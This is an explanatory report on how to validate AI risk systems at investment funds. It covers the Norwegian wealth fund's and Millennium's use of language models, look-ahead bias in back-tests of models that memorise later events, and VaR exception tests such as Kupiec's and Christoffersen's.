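# Validation and human oversight of AI-generated financial risk recommendations

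## What an AI risk system tells an investment officer, and what has to be shown

An AI risk system is software that an investment firm uses to watch a portfolio for possible losses. It estimates how much the portfolio could lose, flags holdings that need attention, and recommends what to do about them, with reasons in ordinary prose. It sends all this to the investment officer, the senior person who makes and is accountable for decisions about the portfolio. Before relying on the system, the officer needs to know whether it is fit for its stated use. Validation, which is testing by people who did not build the system, is meant to establish this.

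Investment firms have used statistical models of loss for decades. Language models are newer. They are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can process filings and news in many languages, query a risk database and draft a recommendation. Anyone can compare a statistical model's number with later losses, but a language model's persuasive sentence about a company is easy to accept and can take an afternoon to check.

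### The four outputs and where they come from

A hypothetical fund holds 2,000 listed companies in equal weights, so each makes up 0.05% of the portfolio. An adverse event is the outcome a warning is meant to anticipate, which for this fund is a fall of 30% or more against the company's sector within a quarter. Every quarter 20 holdings suffer one, so the base rate, the share of holdings that suffer an adverse event in a period, is 1%. No officer can read everything published about 2,000 companies, which is the practical case for having a system do the first reading.

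Such a system can give the officer four kinds of output, and each can be wrong in its own way.

| Output | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate: a number for possible loss | The fund's one-day value at risk at the 1% level | Losses go beyond the number on far more than 1% of days |
| Flag: a warning that a holding or exposure needs attention | "Possible fraud at a subsidiary" | No adverse event follows within the quarter |
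| Suggested action: what to do about the flag | "Sell half the position" | After costs, the fund ends up worse off than if it had kept the shares |
| Written explanation: the reasons | "The auditor resigned over unpaid supplier debts" | The filings contain no such resignation |

Two common risk estimates are value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall. VaR is the loss that should be exceeded only on a stated share of days. If *L* is tomorrow's loss, the 1% VaR is the number *v* for which P(*L* > *v*) = 1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those worst days, or E[*L* | *L* > *v*]. The simplest way to estimate both is to apply the market moves of, say, the last 1,000 trading days to today's positions and sort the resulting losses. The 1% VaR is then the loss that only ten of those days exceed, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those ten days. Two portfolios can have the same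 VaR but very different expected shortfalls if one's ten worst losses are all just above the VaR and the other's include a catastrophic loss.

The system uses three kinds of data. Position data record what the fund holds and how much. Market data supply prices, interest rates and volatilities. Documents include company filings, news, court records and the firm's own notes. Statistical models turn the positions and market data into risk estimates. The language model processes the documents, retrieves figures from the risk database when needed, and drafts the flags, suggested actions and explanations. The officer sees the result as one report.

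The data company Snowflake describes one such arrangement at the New York hedge fund ExodusPoint in *ExodusPoint Gives Portfolio Managers Subsecond AI Answers on Live Risk Data*. A portfolio manager asks an AI assistant for the interest-rate exposure of a complex set of positions. The query runs on live data sets of more than 150 billion rows, and the answer has to match the firm's own definition of that exposure. ExodusPoint's staff spent years writing down those definitions so that a language model could use them, and the platform records where every number came from. This is a vendor's account of a customer. It is useful for understanding how the system is built but gives no error rates, although Snowflake does warn that a confidently wrong answer is "far worse than no answer at all".

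An error can enter anywhere along that chain. The position file may be a day old. The statistical model may assume calmer markets than the ones the fund is in. The language model may confuse two companies with similar names, or give a reason that no document supports. The officer cannot tell from the finished page which of these has happened. A good test score for the language model alone is therefore weak evidence that the recommendation is sound, and validators have to test the whole chain as the firm runs it. In *Agentic risk management could arrive 'sooner than we think'* (September 2026), Lipsky reported a similar worry from the Risk Live conference, that the models are capable but banks lack the platform and governance to safely run systems that act with some independence.

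### Two deployments

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, holds stakes in around 7,200 companies, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*. The team that monitors environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks began using Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, in its daily work in November 2024, a spokesperson told TradeArabia.

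Norges Bank Investment Management, the fund's manager, describes the system in *Responsible investment 2025*, published in February 2026. On a company's first day in the equity portfolio, language models scan public information about it, including material that commercial data vendors do not usually cover. If they find a risk related to one of the fund's key themes, they search further and write a summary. Staff receive a daily risk assessment of the previous day's investments. Within 24 hours of a purchase, the tools flag companies with potential links to, for example, forced labour, corruption or fraud. Staff always review the information before they make an investment or risk decision. The system produces flags and explanations, and people apparently decide from the start whether to sell, talk to the company or do nothing.

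Norges Bank Investment Management's one claim about results is that "in multiple instances" it identified and sold such investments before the broader market reacted, and so avoided potential losses. It finds the tools most valuable for smaller companies in emerging markets, where a scandal may appear only in a local-language newspaper. That is plausible, but an outsider would also have the most trouble checking a flag on these companies.

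How many companies did the tools flag? How many of those flags did staff dismiss, and how many companies that passed the screen turned out later to have a serious problem? The fund publishes none of these figures, so its misses and false alarms are unknown. It does publish counts for its sustainability monitoring as a whole:

- 423 companies analysed before they entered the benchmark index, with 17 decisions to sell or stay out
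- 695 companies in the quarterly monitoring, with 1 such decision
- 200 in the daily monitoring of news, with 18
- 281 in studies of particular markets and themes, with 22

The 58 decisions provide a rough denominator, and few firms disclose as much. But the counts do not separate cases that began with an AI flag from the rest, and they cover only what staff decided, not what later happened to the companies.

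Other published figures about the same fund concern speed and cost. Anthropic's *20% time savings with Claude AI* reports a saving of more than 20% of employees' weekly time on AI-assisted tasks, based on the fund's internal surveys. The fund's staff also compared several language models on finance tasks, with people judging the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest. Anthropic does not give the scores, and the highest-scoring model could still have given many wrong answers. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) reported that the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, put the investment in AI at "millions of crowns" and the benefits "in the billions". He gave no specific figures or timeframe.

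Fund officials told a seminar covered by Reuters that AI systems would eventually make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still make errors. This remark is less flattering to the tools, but it is the most useful one for an officer in the same position. The officials gave no error rate here either, but they use the tools every day and have no reason to understate their performance.

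Millennium, a hedge fund manager, is at an earlier stage. *Millennium y Anthropic desarrollarán un analista de riesgos basado en inteligencia artificial*, published by Perfil, puts its assets at more than $92 billion. The trade publication FOW (2026) reported on 7 August 2026 that Millennium had announced plans the day before to develop a "digital risk analyst" with Anthropic. Millennium describes a "supervised AI teammate" that will speed up the analysis of risk positions, help explain daily changes in the firm's risk, and form opinions on exposure across asset classes. An Anthropic executive adds that Millennium's risk managers will use the model to deliver automated recommendations. If the firms build all of this, the tool will come closer than the Norwegian one to producing all four outputs.

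Anthropic lists three safeguards: the tool logs its reasoning, tests its actions in isolated environments, and requires human experts to evaluate and approve its decisions. The log would make validation much easier, since a validator could see which data went into any recommendation. But the two companies have yet to "build, pilot and optimize" the tool, in Millennium's words, and neither has published test results or counts of misses or false alarms. That is understandable at this stage, but it means the announcement is not evidence that digital risk analysts work.

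Millennium's staff already use AI in risk work. In *mChats with Scott Rofey*, the firm's head of cross-asset risk mentions using it to summarize market content, query market and risk data to understand changes, and try out models in code. He mostly praises AI for making these tasks faster and easier, which doesn't show that its output is correct.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Suppose the example fund had no AI and instead flagged 100 of its 2,000 companies at random each quarter. It would flag 5% of its holdings, so on average it would catch one of the quarter's 20 adverse events, or four a year. Its chance of catching at least two in a year would be above 90%. If it sold the companies it flagged, it could truthfully write in its annual report almost every year that in multiple instances it had sold a holding before the market reacted.

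Nothing suggests that the Norwegian tools are as bad as a hat. The trouble is that the published sentence would be true either way, so it cannot help an officer tell a good system from a useless one. For that the officer needs four counts: flagged holdings that suffered an adverse event, flagged holdings that did not, unflagged holdings that did, and unflagged holdings that did not. A list of successes fills in part of the first count and leaves the other three blank. (Precision and recall, the usual summary measures, are ratios of these counts.)

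People remember the company that collapsed a month after they sold it. But when they sell a company on a false alarm, it leaves the portfolio, and if its shares then rise by a quarter, no report shows the gain the fund gave up. To fill in the missing figures, somebody has to keep tracking the companies the fund sold and check whether a flag came before each adverse event in the portfolio.

Whether a risk decision looks right can depend on when it is assessed. Norges Bank Investment Management describes selling its shares in a steel producer in 2018 over failures in safety and environmental compliance. In the first years after the sale, the shares tracked the market and then did slightly better than it. Anyone who assessed the sale during that outperformance would have called it a mistake. The shares later fell behind, and by 2025 the sale had earned the fund 115 million kroner relative to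 the market. The sale came years before the fund's language models and is not evidence about them, but it shows why the example fund defines its adverse event in advance, with a size (30%), a benchmark (the sector) and a deadline (the quarter). Without all three, someone defending the system could count almost any flag as a success by waiting long enough.

The Norwegian figures also show that a single success may not represent the overall result. In 2025 the fund gained 52 million kroner by avoiding one small consumer staples company with signs of fraudulent accounts. That year, its risk-based divestments as a whole lowered the return on its equity portfolio by 0.04 percentage points, though since 2012 they have added 0.68 points, or about 12 billion kroner. Norges Bank Investment Management deserves credit for publishing the total alongside the example, because the total includes the decisions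 that lost money. However, the total cannot be used to measure the AI tools' performance, because most of the fund's 633 divestment decisions since 2012 were made before the tools existed, and the fund does not give a separate figure for those that began with an AI flag.

### Three claims inside "reliable enough"

When a vendor or an in-house team calls a system reliable enough to use, the phrase usually runs together three claims:

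1. The output matches outcomes.
2. Acting on the output improves results after costs.
3. Officers decide better with the system than without it.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, and a buyer can expect most disappointments to come from systems that meet one claim but not another.

Testers can check whether the system's output matches outcomes without involving an officer. At the example fund, they would save the list of flags on the first day of the quarter, wait three months, and compare it with the 20 holdings that suffered an adverse event. They would also compare the VaR with the losses of each following day. Live testing of this kind is slow because the fund produces only 80 adverse events in a year, and a system that catches 40 of them may be hard to tell from one that catches 48. A back-test is faster because it runs the system on past data and compares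 its output with what then happened. Ten years of history would give 800 adverse events in an afternoon. But back-tests may be unreliable for a language model, because its training text may include news of the collapses it is supposed to predict.

Even if the flags match outcomes, the fund may gain nothing from acting on them. A holding makes up 0.05% of the portfolio, so a fall of exactly 30% against the sector costs the fund 0.015% of its value, and 20 such falls in a quarter cost it 0.3%. That is the most the fund could save if every fall is of that size and the officer avoids each one completely and at no cost. Some flags will arrive when the price has already dropped halfway, and selling then avoids only the second half of the loss. Trading also costs money, and false alarms lead to sales of sound companies, some of which then do well. Showing that the fund benefits requires comparing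 the portfolio after the suggested actions with the same portfolio without them, after costs and across every suggestion, not only the memorable ones. The Norwegian divestment totals are roughly this kind of comparison, but for decisions made by people.

A profit on a system's suggested actions is also weak evidence that its flags have anything to do with adverse events. If the system suggests many sales and the proceeds go into cash, its suggestions will look good in any quarter when the whole market falls, whichever companies it picks.

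Firms test the claim about officers least, judging by what these two have published, but their assurances depend on it. An officer can err through overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring its output when it is right. Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely automation bias. At the example fund, an officer who sells a holding in a healthy company because of a fluent paragraph about fraud has over-relied. An officer who has seen a dozen false alarms since Monday and dismisses the flag on a company that loses 40% by the end of the quarter has under-relied. The same officer can make both errors in the same week.

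An accurate system can fail to improve decisions if officers discard its correct flags and act on the wrong ones. A mediocre system might still help officers who quickly spot its mistakes. A firm cannot tell from accuracy figures which of these it has. It can only find out by comparing the decisions that officers of similar experience make on the same cases with and without the system's output. Such experiments have produced enough surprises that a firm should not assume the result. Reported time savings are no substitute for this comparison, because an analyst who finishes five days' work in four may have spent less time on drudgery or less on checking.

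Both firms respond to concerns about errors by pointing to human review. The Norwegian staff always look at the information before they decide, and Millennium's experts will have to approve what the digital risk analyst proposes. There is no reason to doubt these descriptions, but they don't show how well reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer who approved everything would also be following the procedure. An officer who wants to rely on the review should ask for two figures that neither firm has published: the share of wrong flags reaching reviewers that they stopped, and the share of correct flags that they rejected.

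## Building a back-test when the model may already know the outcome

A back-test is much faster than live testing, so vendors will prefer it. But it is worth running only if the system is limited, on each past date, to information an investment officer could have had then. Quantitative investors have long known how to restrict their data this way. A language model makes this harder because it may have learned about later events during training.

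### The procedure

The validators start by writing down what they will count, before anyone runs the back-test. The example fund's definition of an adverse event already has a size, a benchmark and a deadline, but it also needs to specify which sector index to use and whether the quarter starts on the day of the flag or on the first day of the calendar quarter. It should also cover a company that stops trading on day 20, either because it went bankrupt or because a rival bought it at a premium. The fund might count a bankruptcy as an adverse event but not a takeover. If the validators settle these points after seeing the results, they can shift the score in either direction, even when acting in good faith.

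Next, the validators rebuild what was known on each test date, starting with the accounts. Suppose a company reports a healthy profit for 2019 and restates it as a loss in 2021, after an investigation. If a database keeps only the latest figures, it will give the system the loss dated 2019, and the system will appear to have spotted the trouble two years early. The validators therefore need the figures as the company first published them. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) took this precaution with economic statistics in *The Memorization Problem*, using growth, inflation and payroll figures from a Philadelphia Federal Reserve data set that preserves the first estimates.

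The list of holdings needs the same care. If the validators test today's 2,000 companies over past years, they leave out every company that failed along the way, an error called survivorship bias. If 200 of the 800 adverse events in the fund's ten-year history hit companies that later left the stock exchange, a test on the survivors has only 600 events, and the apparent base rate drops from 1% to about 0.75%. The missing 200 probably include the collapses the officer most wanted a warning about. To avoid this, the validators need a list of what the fund held on each date, including companies it has since sold, with prices up to the last day of trading.

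Publication times matter too. A company may publish its accounts for the quarter to 31 March in the middle of May, so a test dated 1 April cannot use them. With news, the hour can matter. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) matched every headline to a price at which someone could still have traded. They used the next opening price for news between 4 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the day's closing price for news at other times. If a fund measures outcomes over a quarter, timing errors of a few hours matter less, but errors of weeks still matter.

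Then the validators freeze the model, the prompt and the tools. They use a single dated version of the model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues, for example, used a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o and set its temperature (the setting for randomness) to zero so that others could repeat the work. The prompt has to stay fixed because rewording it until the ten-year score improves fits it to those ten years. This overfitting is a larger danger once the fund tests suggested actions.

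The validators then run the system for every test date, save all its output, including each decision not to flag, and compare it with the list of adverse events to fill in the four counts. They should report results separately for dates before and after the model's training cutoff, which is the date of its latest training data. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) treats this split as the minimum.

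### What the training data adds

All of these steps clean the input, but a model with a 2025 training cutoff can receive a perfectly reconstructed file from 2019 and still produce a contaminated answer, because its training data included news from 2020. Look-ahead bias is any back-test error caused by information that was not available on the test date. Here, that information comes from the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

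Lopez-Lira and colleagues explain look-ahead bias by comparing two models. The validators want the answer of a model with parameters θ(*I*ₜ), trained only on the information *I*ₜ that existed at date *t*, but the model they have is θ(*I*ₐₗₗ), trained on everything. The back-test has look-ahead bias if the two models would answer the same question differently. For example, a model trained on data up to 2007 might label an upbeat 2007 article about the housing market optimistic, while one also trained on data from the 2008 crisis might label it negative.

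The distinction also shows which tasks are exposed. An analyst who knows what happened next will still copy out the same auditor's name, filing date and reported profit, so validators can usually test that kind of extraction on old documents. But knowing the outcome may well change her view of a text's tone or of which remarks matter. Lopez-Lira and colleagues count even extracting all the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call (a company's conference call with analysts about its results) as exposed, because hindsight affects which remarks look like risks. Every flag the example fund's system produces depends on that kind of judgement.

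Sarkar and Vafa have a definition that leads to a test. Write the outcome as

*Y*ₜ₊₁ = μ(*X*ₜ; *I*ₜ) + ε,

where μ is the best prediction anyone could make from the text *X*ₜ and the information *I*ₜ, and ε is the rest. Nothing available at date *t* can correlate with ε. If a system's predictions do correlate with it, later information has got in. In practice this means looking for successes that nobody could have had.

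Sarkar and Vafa found leaks of later information when they gave a language model earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls were held, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In one answer, Llama 2, a model from Meta, listed the pandemic among Zoom's risks based on a call held on 5 September 2019. Sarkar and Vafa also asked a model to predict the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. Economists treat such races as close to a coin toss, yet the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time. Correct answers that the model could not have derived from the information supplied prove a leak, but a test that finds none does not rule one out, because most leaks will be less obvious than a named virus.

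Glasserman and Lin had found a year earlier that hindsight does not always improve a model's back-test results. They asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, bought or sold short accordingly, and held for a day. They then repeated this with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". The headlines ran from January 2015 to September 2021, all inside the training data, so hiding the names should have lowered returns if memory was helping. Instead, the average daily return rose from 10.74 to 13.84 basis points (a basis point is 0.01%) with Thomson Reuters headlines about large US companies. It also rose from 25.08 to 30.97 with headlines scraped from the web, though chance could more easily explain that difference.

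Their explanation is that general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan, the model called the news bad for Allergan if it saw the name and good if it did not. Allergan's shares rose 6% at once, but fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. The model may have been drawing on that later fall in its training data. This is only a guess about one case, but it suggests why a one-day test and a one-quarter test could give different results, since such hindsight will look more like skill as the horizon lengthens.

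GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old models now. In a larger study, Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o's memory directly by asking it for past figures and giving it only the name of the series and the date. For months before its cutoff of October 2023, the model's average error was 0.03 percentage points for US unemployment and 0.15 points for economic growth. These errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points for the period from the cutoff to February 2025. For monthly changes in payrolls, its average error rounded to zero over the last ten years of its training period and was 97.4% after the cutoff.

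Hindsight could inflate the example fund's score. Assume that without it the system would flag 40% of the 800 adverse events, or 320. Assume also that the training data covered the aftermath of the 240 most heavily reported events, and that the system flags all of those. If it flags 40% of the other 560, or 224, the total is 464. The back-test would then show that the system flags 58% of adverse events, when it would flag only 40% in the live portfolio. The system would also not flag shaky companies whose later recovery was in the training data, so false alarms would look rarer in the back-test than they would be in live use.

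Back-testing on smaller companies offers some protection against recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled the share prices of prominent companies better than those of others. But small companies get more coverage when they collapse, so adverse events are probably easier for a model to recall than ordinary quarters at companies of the same size.

### Telling the model to forget, and hiding the names

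The cheapest remedy is an instruction: use only information from before this date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth in a given quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. Beyond the model's real cutoff it was right 40% of the time. (That stretch contained only five quarters, so 40% presumably means two.)

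A lower score after the instruction would not have shown that the instruction worked either, because a correct answer could still come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a genuine failure or the model imitating someone who does not know. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no prompt of this kind can recover what a model without the later data would have answered, so a vendor who relies on one has not dealt with the problem. The same holds for extra training meant to make a model forget, unless someone can look inside the model and check that the information is gone.

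Masking goes further by removing names, dates and figures from the documents, but it often fails because the remaining text identifies the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked an earnings call from the furniture maker Ethan Allen until little remained beyond remarks about production bottlenecks and backlogs, and GPT-4o still named the company, the quarter and the year. It also identified every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Sarkar and Vafa recovered 70% of company names from segments of calls with the names removed. As with the impossible successes, asking the model to name the company can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, because the outcome may still affect the answer through the industry or the state of the economy.

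Heavier masking removes information, and the loss would be severe for the example fund. A warning of possible fraud at a subsidiary depends on who the subsidiary is, who audits it and which supplier is suing it. Without those details, the validators would be testing a different and much weaker system.

### Models that stop at a date

In principle, a model trained only on text from before the test date contains no information about the outcome. Researchers have built families of such models, including Time Machine GPT and ChronoGPT, in which each model's training text ends at a different date. But Sarkar and Vafa point out that the selection of text can still reveal later events. If someone assembles the training text in 2024 from articles about companies that still exist, the selection reveals which companies survived, even if every article dates from before 2015. Survivorship bias can therefore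 enter through the training text as well as through the list of holdings.

Cost is the larger obstacle. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MemGuard-Alpha* that training a single GPT-4-class model costs millions of dollars, and a strict back-test with quarterly tests over ten years would need forty such models. Existing date-limited models are far smaller than the ones investment firms use, so a good back-test of a small historical model provides little evidence about the large current model that will write the fund's flags.

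These models are still useful for estimating how large the bias is. Roy and colleagues describe a study in which He and colleagues used date-limited models and a much larger conventional model to predict next-day returns from news. The two did about equally well after adjusting for risk, and He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias in that setting is modest. Roy and colleagues also cite Benhenda, who found that a DeepSeek model's returns dropped by about 22 percentage points beyond its cutoff. The two results need not conflict. A model may retain few next-day price moves, because they are numerous, small and mostly forgotten, whereas newspapers go on mentioning an event like a 40% fall after an accounting scandal for years. I would therefore expect look-ahead bias to affect the example fund's task more than next-day prediction, though neither study tested this.

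### Correcting the answer as the model writes it

Another group of methods leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score and choosing among the high ones. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, change those scores with the help of two small models, one tuned on material to forget and the other on material to keep:

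adjusted score = large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model).

Words that the "forget" model favours become less likely, and α sets by how much. In their tests, Google's Gemma 3 reproduced significantly fewer of the corporate takeovers it had memorised. Making it forget reports from 2014–2016 and keep those from 2022–2024 also changed which airline shares it picked. However, that experiment removed old news, whereas a back-test needs to remove later news, and the main experiments include no back-test of returns. The method is also sensitive to formatting. If the small models predict a ticker symbol where the large one is about to write a company name, the correction can become noise. For each test date, the example fund would also need a new pair of small models and would have to collect everything written about 2,000 companies after that date as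 the material to forget.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, avoid the extra models. Their method, FINCAD, runs the same model twice. One prompt contains the financial data for the date. The other contains no data, only an instruction that brings out whatever the model has memorised about that share. FINCAD then combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

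Here α varies by share and date. It rises when the model is unusually confident about a particular date without seeing any data, and it can fall to zero.

Li and colleagues let five small open models trade five famous US shares over 2010–2020, a period well inside the models' training data. The correction cut returns by an average of 67.1% for the most affected model, 45.4% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and 19.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Qwen2.5-14B's $100,000 in Nvidia grew to $237,000 with the correction and $1,089,000 without it.

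A lower return does not prove that FINCAD removed memory, because anything that makes a model trade worse also lowers its returns. Li and colleagues answer this partly with results for 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, when the correction hardly changed returns for the three larger models. But for Phi-4 the correction had switched itself off on every trading day of 2025, so the results had to be the same with and without it. This shows that the switch works, but not what the correction removes when it is on.

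The rankings are better evidence. Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by risk-adjusted return in 2010–2020 and again in 2025, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was 0.779 without any remedy and 0.846 with FINCAD. Masking names lowered it to 0.547, and a stronger instruction not to look ahead lowered it to 0.482, so both made the back-test a worse guide to later performance than no remedy. FINCAD's gain is small and disappears when Li and colleagues exclude Qwen2.5-14B.

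The researchers describe the correction as partial. They tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and gave them summaries of prices rather than filings or news. Both methods need the scores the model assigns to words, so a firm that rents a model and receives only finished text cannot use either method as published.

### Detecting what the model has memorised

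Even if nobody can remove the model's memory of past outcomes, validators may be able to detect its effect on a back-test. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) built a test for a whole set of forecasts. They use the model's word probabilities to estimate how likely it is that the training data contained a given prompt, an estimate they call Lookahead Propensity. If forecasts are more accurate where this score is higher, the accuracy comes partly from memory. A version presented in May 2026, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, applies the test to forecasts of share returns from headlines and of companies' capital spending from earnings calls. The officer can use the test to detect contamination in a back-test, but it does not supply a corrected score.

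Roy and colleagues tried to correct for memorisation by filtering out individual signals that looked memorised. In March 2026 they reported a large gain for the filtered portfolio, but they withdrew that result in the paper's second version. They had charged trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own, and had treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days. Their filter also had no effect in 56.7% of cases. After they fixed these errors, no filter beat the unfiltered portfolio on a risk-adjusted basis by more than chance could explain, and leaving out the weakest of their seven models worked better than any filter.

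The detection had also failed. For any given date, only some of the seven models had that date in their training data. The raw scores seemed to separate these models from the rest almost perfectly, reaching 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But some models generally scored higher than others, whatever the text. When Roy and colleagues adjusted for that, the result fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, so the raw scores had been distinguishing between models rather than detecting memorisation. They had 277 trading days of data and estimate that they would have needed about 862 to detect a portfolio effect of the size they observed. Their models were small, so this does not rule out better detectors, and they note that Lookahead Propensity avoids one of the flaws in their own score. For now, an officer should not accept a back-test just because a vendor says it has filtered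 out the memorised cases.

### The clean window

That leaves the clean window, the period after the training cutoff, whose outcomes the model cannot have memorised. Its value depends on the cutoff being right. In *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with these models, the validity of a prediction test depends on what the researcher can guarantee about the training data. The officer should get the cutoff in writing for every model in the system, including any that only sorts documents for retrieval, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues found traces of later economic data even in embeddings, the lists of numbers such models use to represent text.

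Validators can check the model's stated training cutoff by asking it for share prices month by month, with no documents attached, and seeing where accurate recall stops. Asking for exact prices is a better test than asking which companies fell, because a model could guess the weak ones from their reputation. If the model recalls prices from after the stated cutoff, the cutoff is wrong, but failing to recall them does not prove it right.

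Live web search can undo these safeguards. If validators back-test the first quarter in August with search switched on, the system can find an article about the collapse it is supposed to predict. Restricting results by date only partly prevents this, because publishers add new information to old pages. It is safer to switch search off and let the system read only from an archive that records when each document was captured.

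Restricting the back-test to the clean window leaves a small sample. Suppose a vendor releases a model on 1 July with a training cutoff of the previous 31 December. On the first day, the fund has two clean quarters containing 40 adverse events, compared with 800 in its ten-year history. If the system flagged 20 of the 40, its recall (the share of adverse events flagged) is 50%, but with so few events the true figure could be well above or below that. On 1 January the vendor replaces the model with one whose cutoff is 30 June. The first 40 events are now in the training data, so the fund starts again with the 40 from July to December. If this schedule continues, no model ever has more than 80 clean events, and it reaches 80 only on the day it is replaced. The fund can collect more clean events by postponing a replacement, but it must then use an older model. This is one reason to control model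 changes.

The main result has to come from the 40 clean events, even though the sample is small. Using them only to check a result from the 800 older events is unreliable, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that with a small clean sample, a real gap between the two periods can easily look like chance. If the system scores 58% on the old events and 50% on the new ones, the officer cannot tell from 40 events whether the difference is due to memory or luck.

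The fund can enlarge the sample by running the system on companies it does not hold. Another 6,000 companies with the same base rate would add 60 adverse events a quarter, bringing the total over two quarters to 160. However, these events would all come from the same six months, and a system that did well in a calm half-year may do badly in a credit crisis.

The other way to add events is to record the system's output before the outcomes exist. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* does this in a real-time evaluation (2026) of models' estimates of official economic statistics. The example fund can do it with a shadow run, a live trial in which the firm records the system's flags but does not act on them. This adds only 20 adverse events a quarter, but live web search can stay on because the outcomes have not yet been published.

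## Testing the risk estimates

The risk estimate is the system's easiest output to test because every trading day provides an outcome to compare it with. The example fund has only 80 adverse events a year to test its flags against, but about 250 days on which to compare value at risk (VaR) with the day's profit or loss. Look-ahead bias is also a smaller worry when a statistical model calculates each estimate from earlier prices alone. However, VaR concerns rare losses, so most of those 250 days provide little information about whether it is right.

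### Counting exceptions

An exception is a day on which the loss exceeds VaR. The validators compare each evening's VaR with the next day's loss and count the exceptions. An accurate 1% VaR (also called a 99% VaR) produces an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, so the validators have to decide how far the count can differ from 2.5 before they stop attributing the difference to chance.

The usual test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how probable the count would be at the promised exception rate *p* with how probable it would be at the observed rate, *x* exceptions in *n* days:

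LR = 2 × [ *x* ln((*x*/*n*) / *p*) + (*n* − *x*) ln((1 − *x*/*n*) / (1 − *p*)) ].

The statistic is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. For an accurate model and a long enough record, it exceeds 3.84 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the critical value at the 5% level. A model with six exceptions in 250 days passes, because the statistic is 2 × [6 ln 2.4 + 244 ln(0.976/0.99)], or about 3.56. With seven exceptions the statistic is about 5.50 and the model fails. A year with no exceptions also fails, at 5.03, because the test rejects a VaR that is too high as well as one that is too low.

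The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, gives the chances that a bad model would pass a test based on 250 independent days.

| True exception rate | Chance of six or fewer exceptions | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 98.6% | 89.2% |
| 2% | 76.4% | 43.9% |
| 3% | 37.5% | 12.8% |
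| 4% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 0.5% |

A model that produces twice the promised number of exceptions still passes a one-year test, with six or fewer exceptions, about three times in four. Suppose an officer thinks a new model is equally likely to have a true exception rate of 1% or 2%. If the model passes, the probability that its true rate is 1% rises from 50% to only 56%. A one-year pass is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate, even if a vendor offers it as proof.

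More data make a bad model easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. Over 1,000 days, Kupiec's test passes a model with 5 to 16 exceptions, and a model with a true exception rate of 2% still falls in that range about 22% of the time. The fund should run the statistical model over its full ten-year history, using the portfolio it held on each date. It should check individual years as well as the total, because two very bad years may not show in the total if the other eight were quiet.

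### Exceptions that come together

Kupiec's test does not account for when exceptions occur. Six exceptions spread across a year and six in one fortnight give the same test statistic, 3.56, but the second pattern is much worse for the fund because the losses accumulate before anyone can respond. Such clustering also suggests that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become more volatile.

Christoffersen's test of 1998 looks for this by asking whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. Let π₀₁ be the share of exceptions among days that follow a quiet day, and π₁₁ the share among days that follow an exception. Let *n*₀₁ be the number of times an exception followed a quiet day, and so on for the other pairs. The log-likelihood of the record is

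ln *L* = *n*₀₀ ln(1 − π₀₁) + *n*₀₁ ln π₀₁ + *n*₁₀ ln(1 − π₁₁) + *n*₁₁ ln π₁₁.

The validators calculate this once with the two observed shares and once with a single overall share in place of both. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two results, and the critical value is again 3.84. If no two of the fund's six exceptions fall on consecutive trading days, the statistic is about 0.30. If three of them fall on consecutive days, it is about 8.14, and the model fails the test.

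But the test looks back only one day, so six exceptions on alternate trading days, all within eleven days, also give 0.30 and pass. Other tests use the gaps between exceptions and can detect such a cluster, but a chart of the exceptions by date would show it at once. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2014) reports that the industry still prefers to inspect such clusters by eye.

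Validators can also add the Kupiec and Christoffersen statistics and compare the sum with 5.99. With seven well-separated exceptions, the sum is 5.50 + 0.40 = 5.90 and the risk estimates pass, although they fail Kupiec's test alone. The fund therefore has to choose its test before it counts the exceptions.

### The Basel zones, and which losses to count

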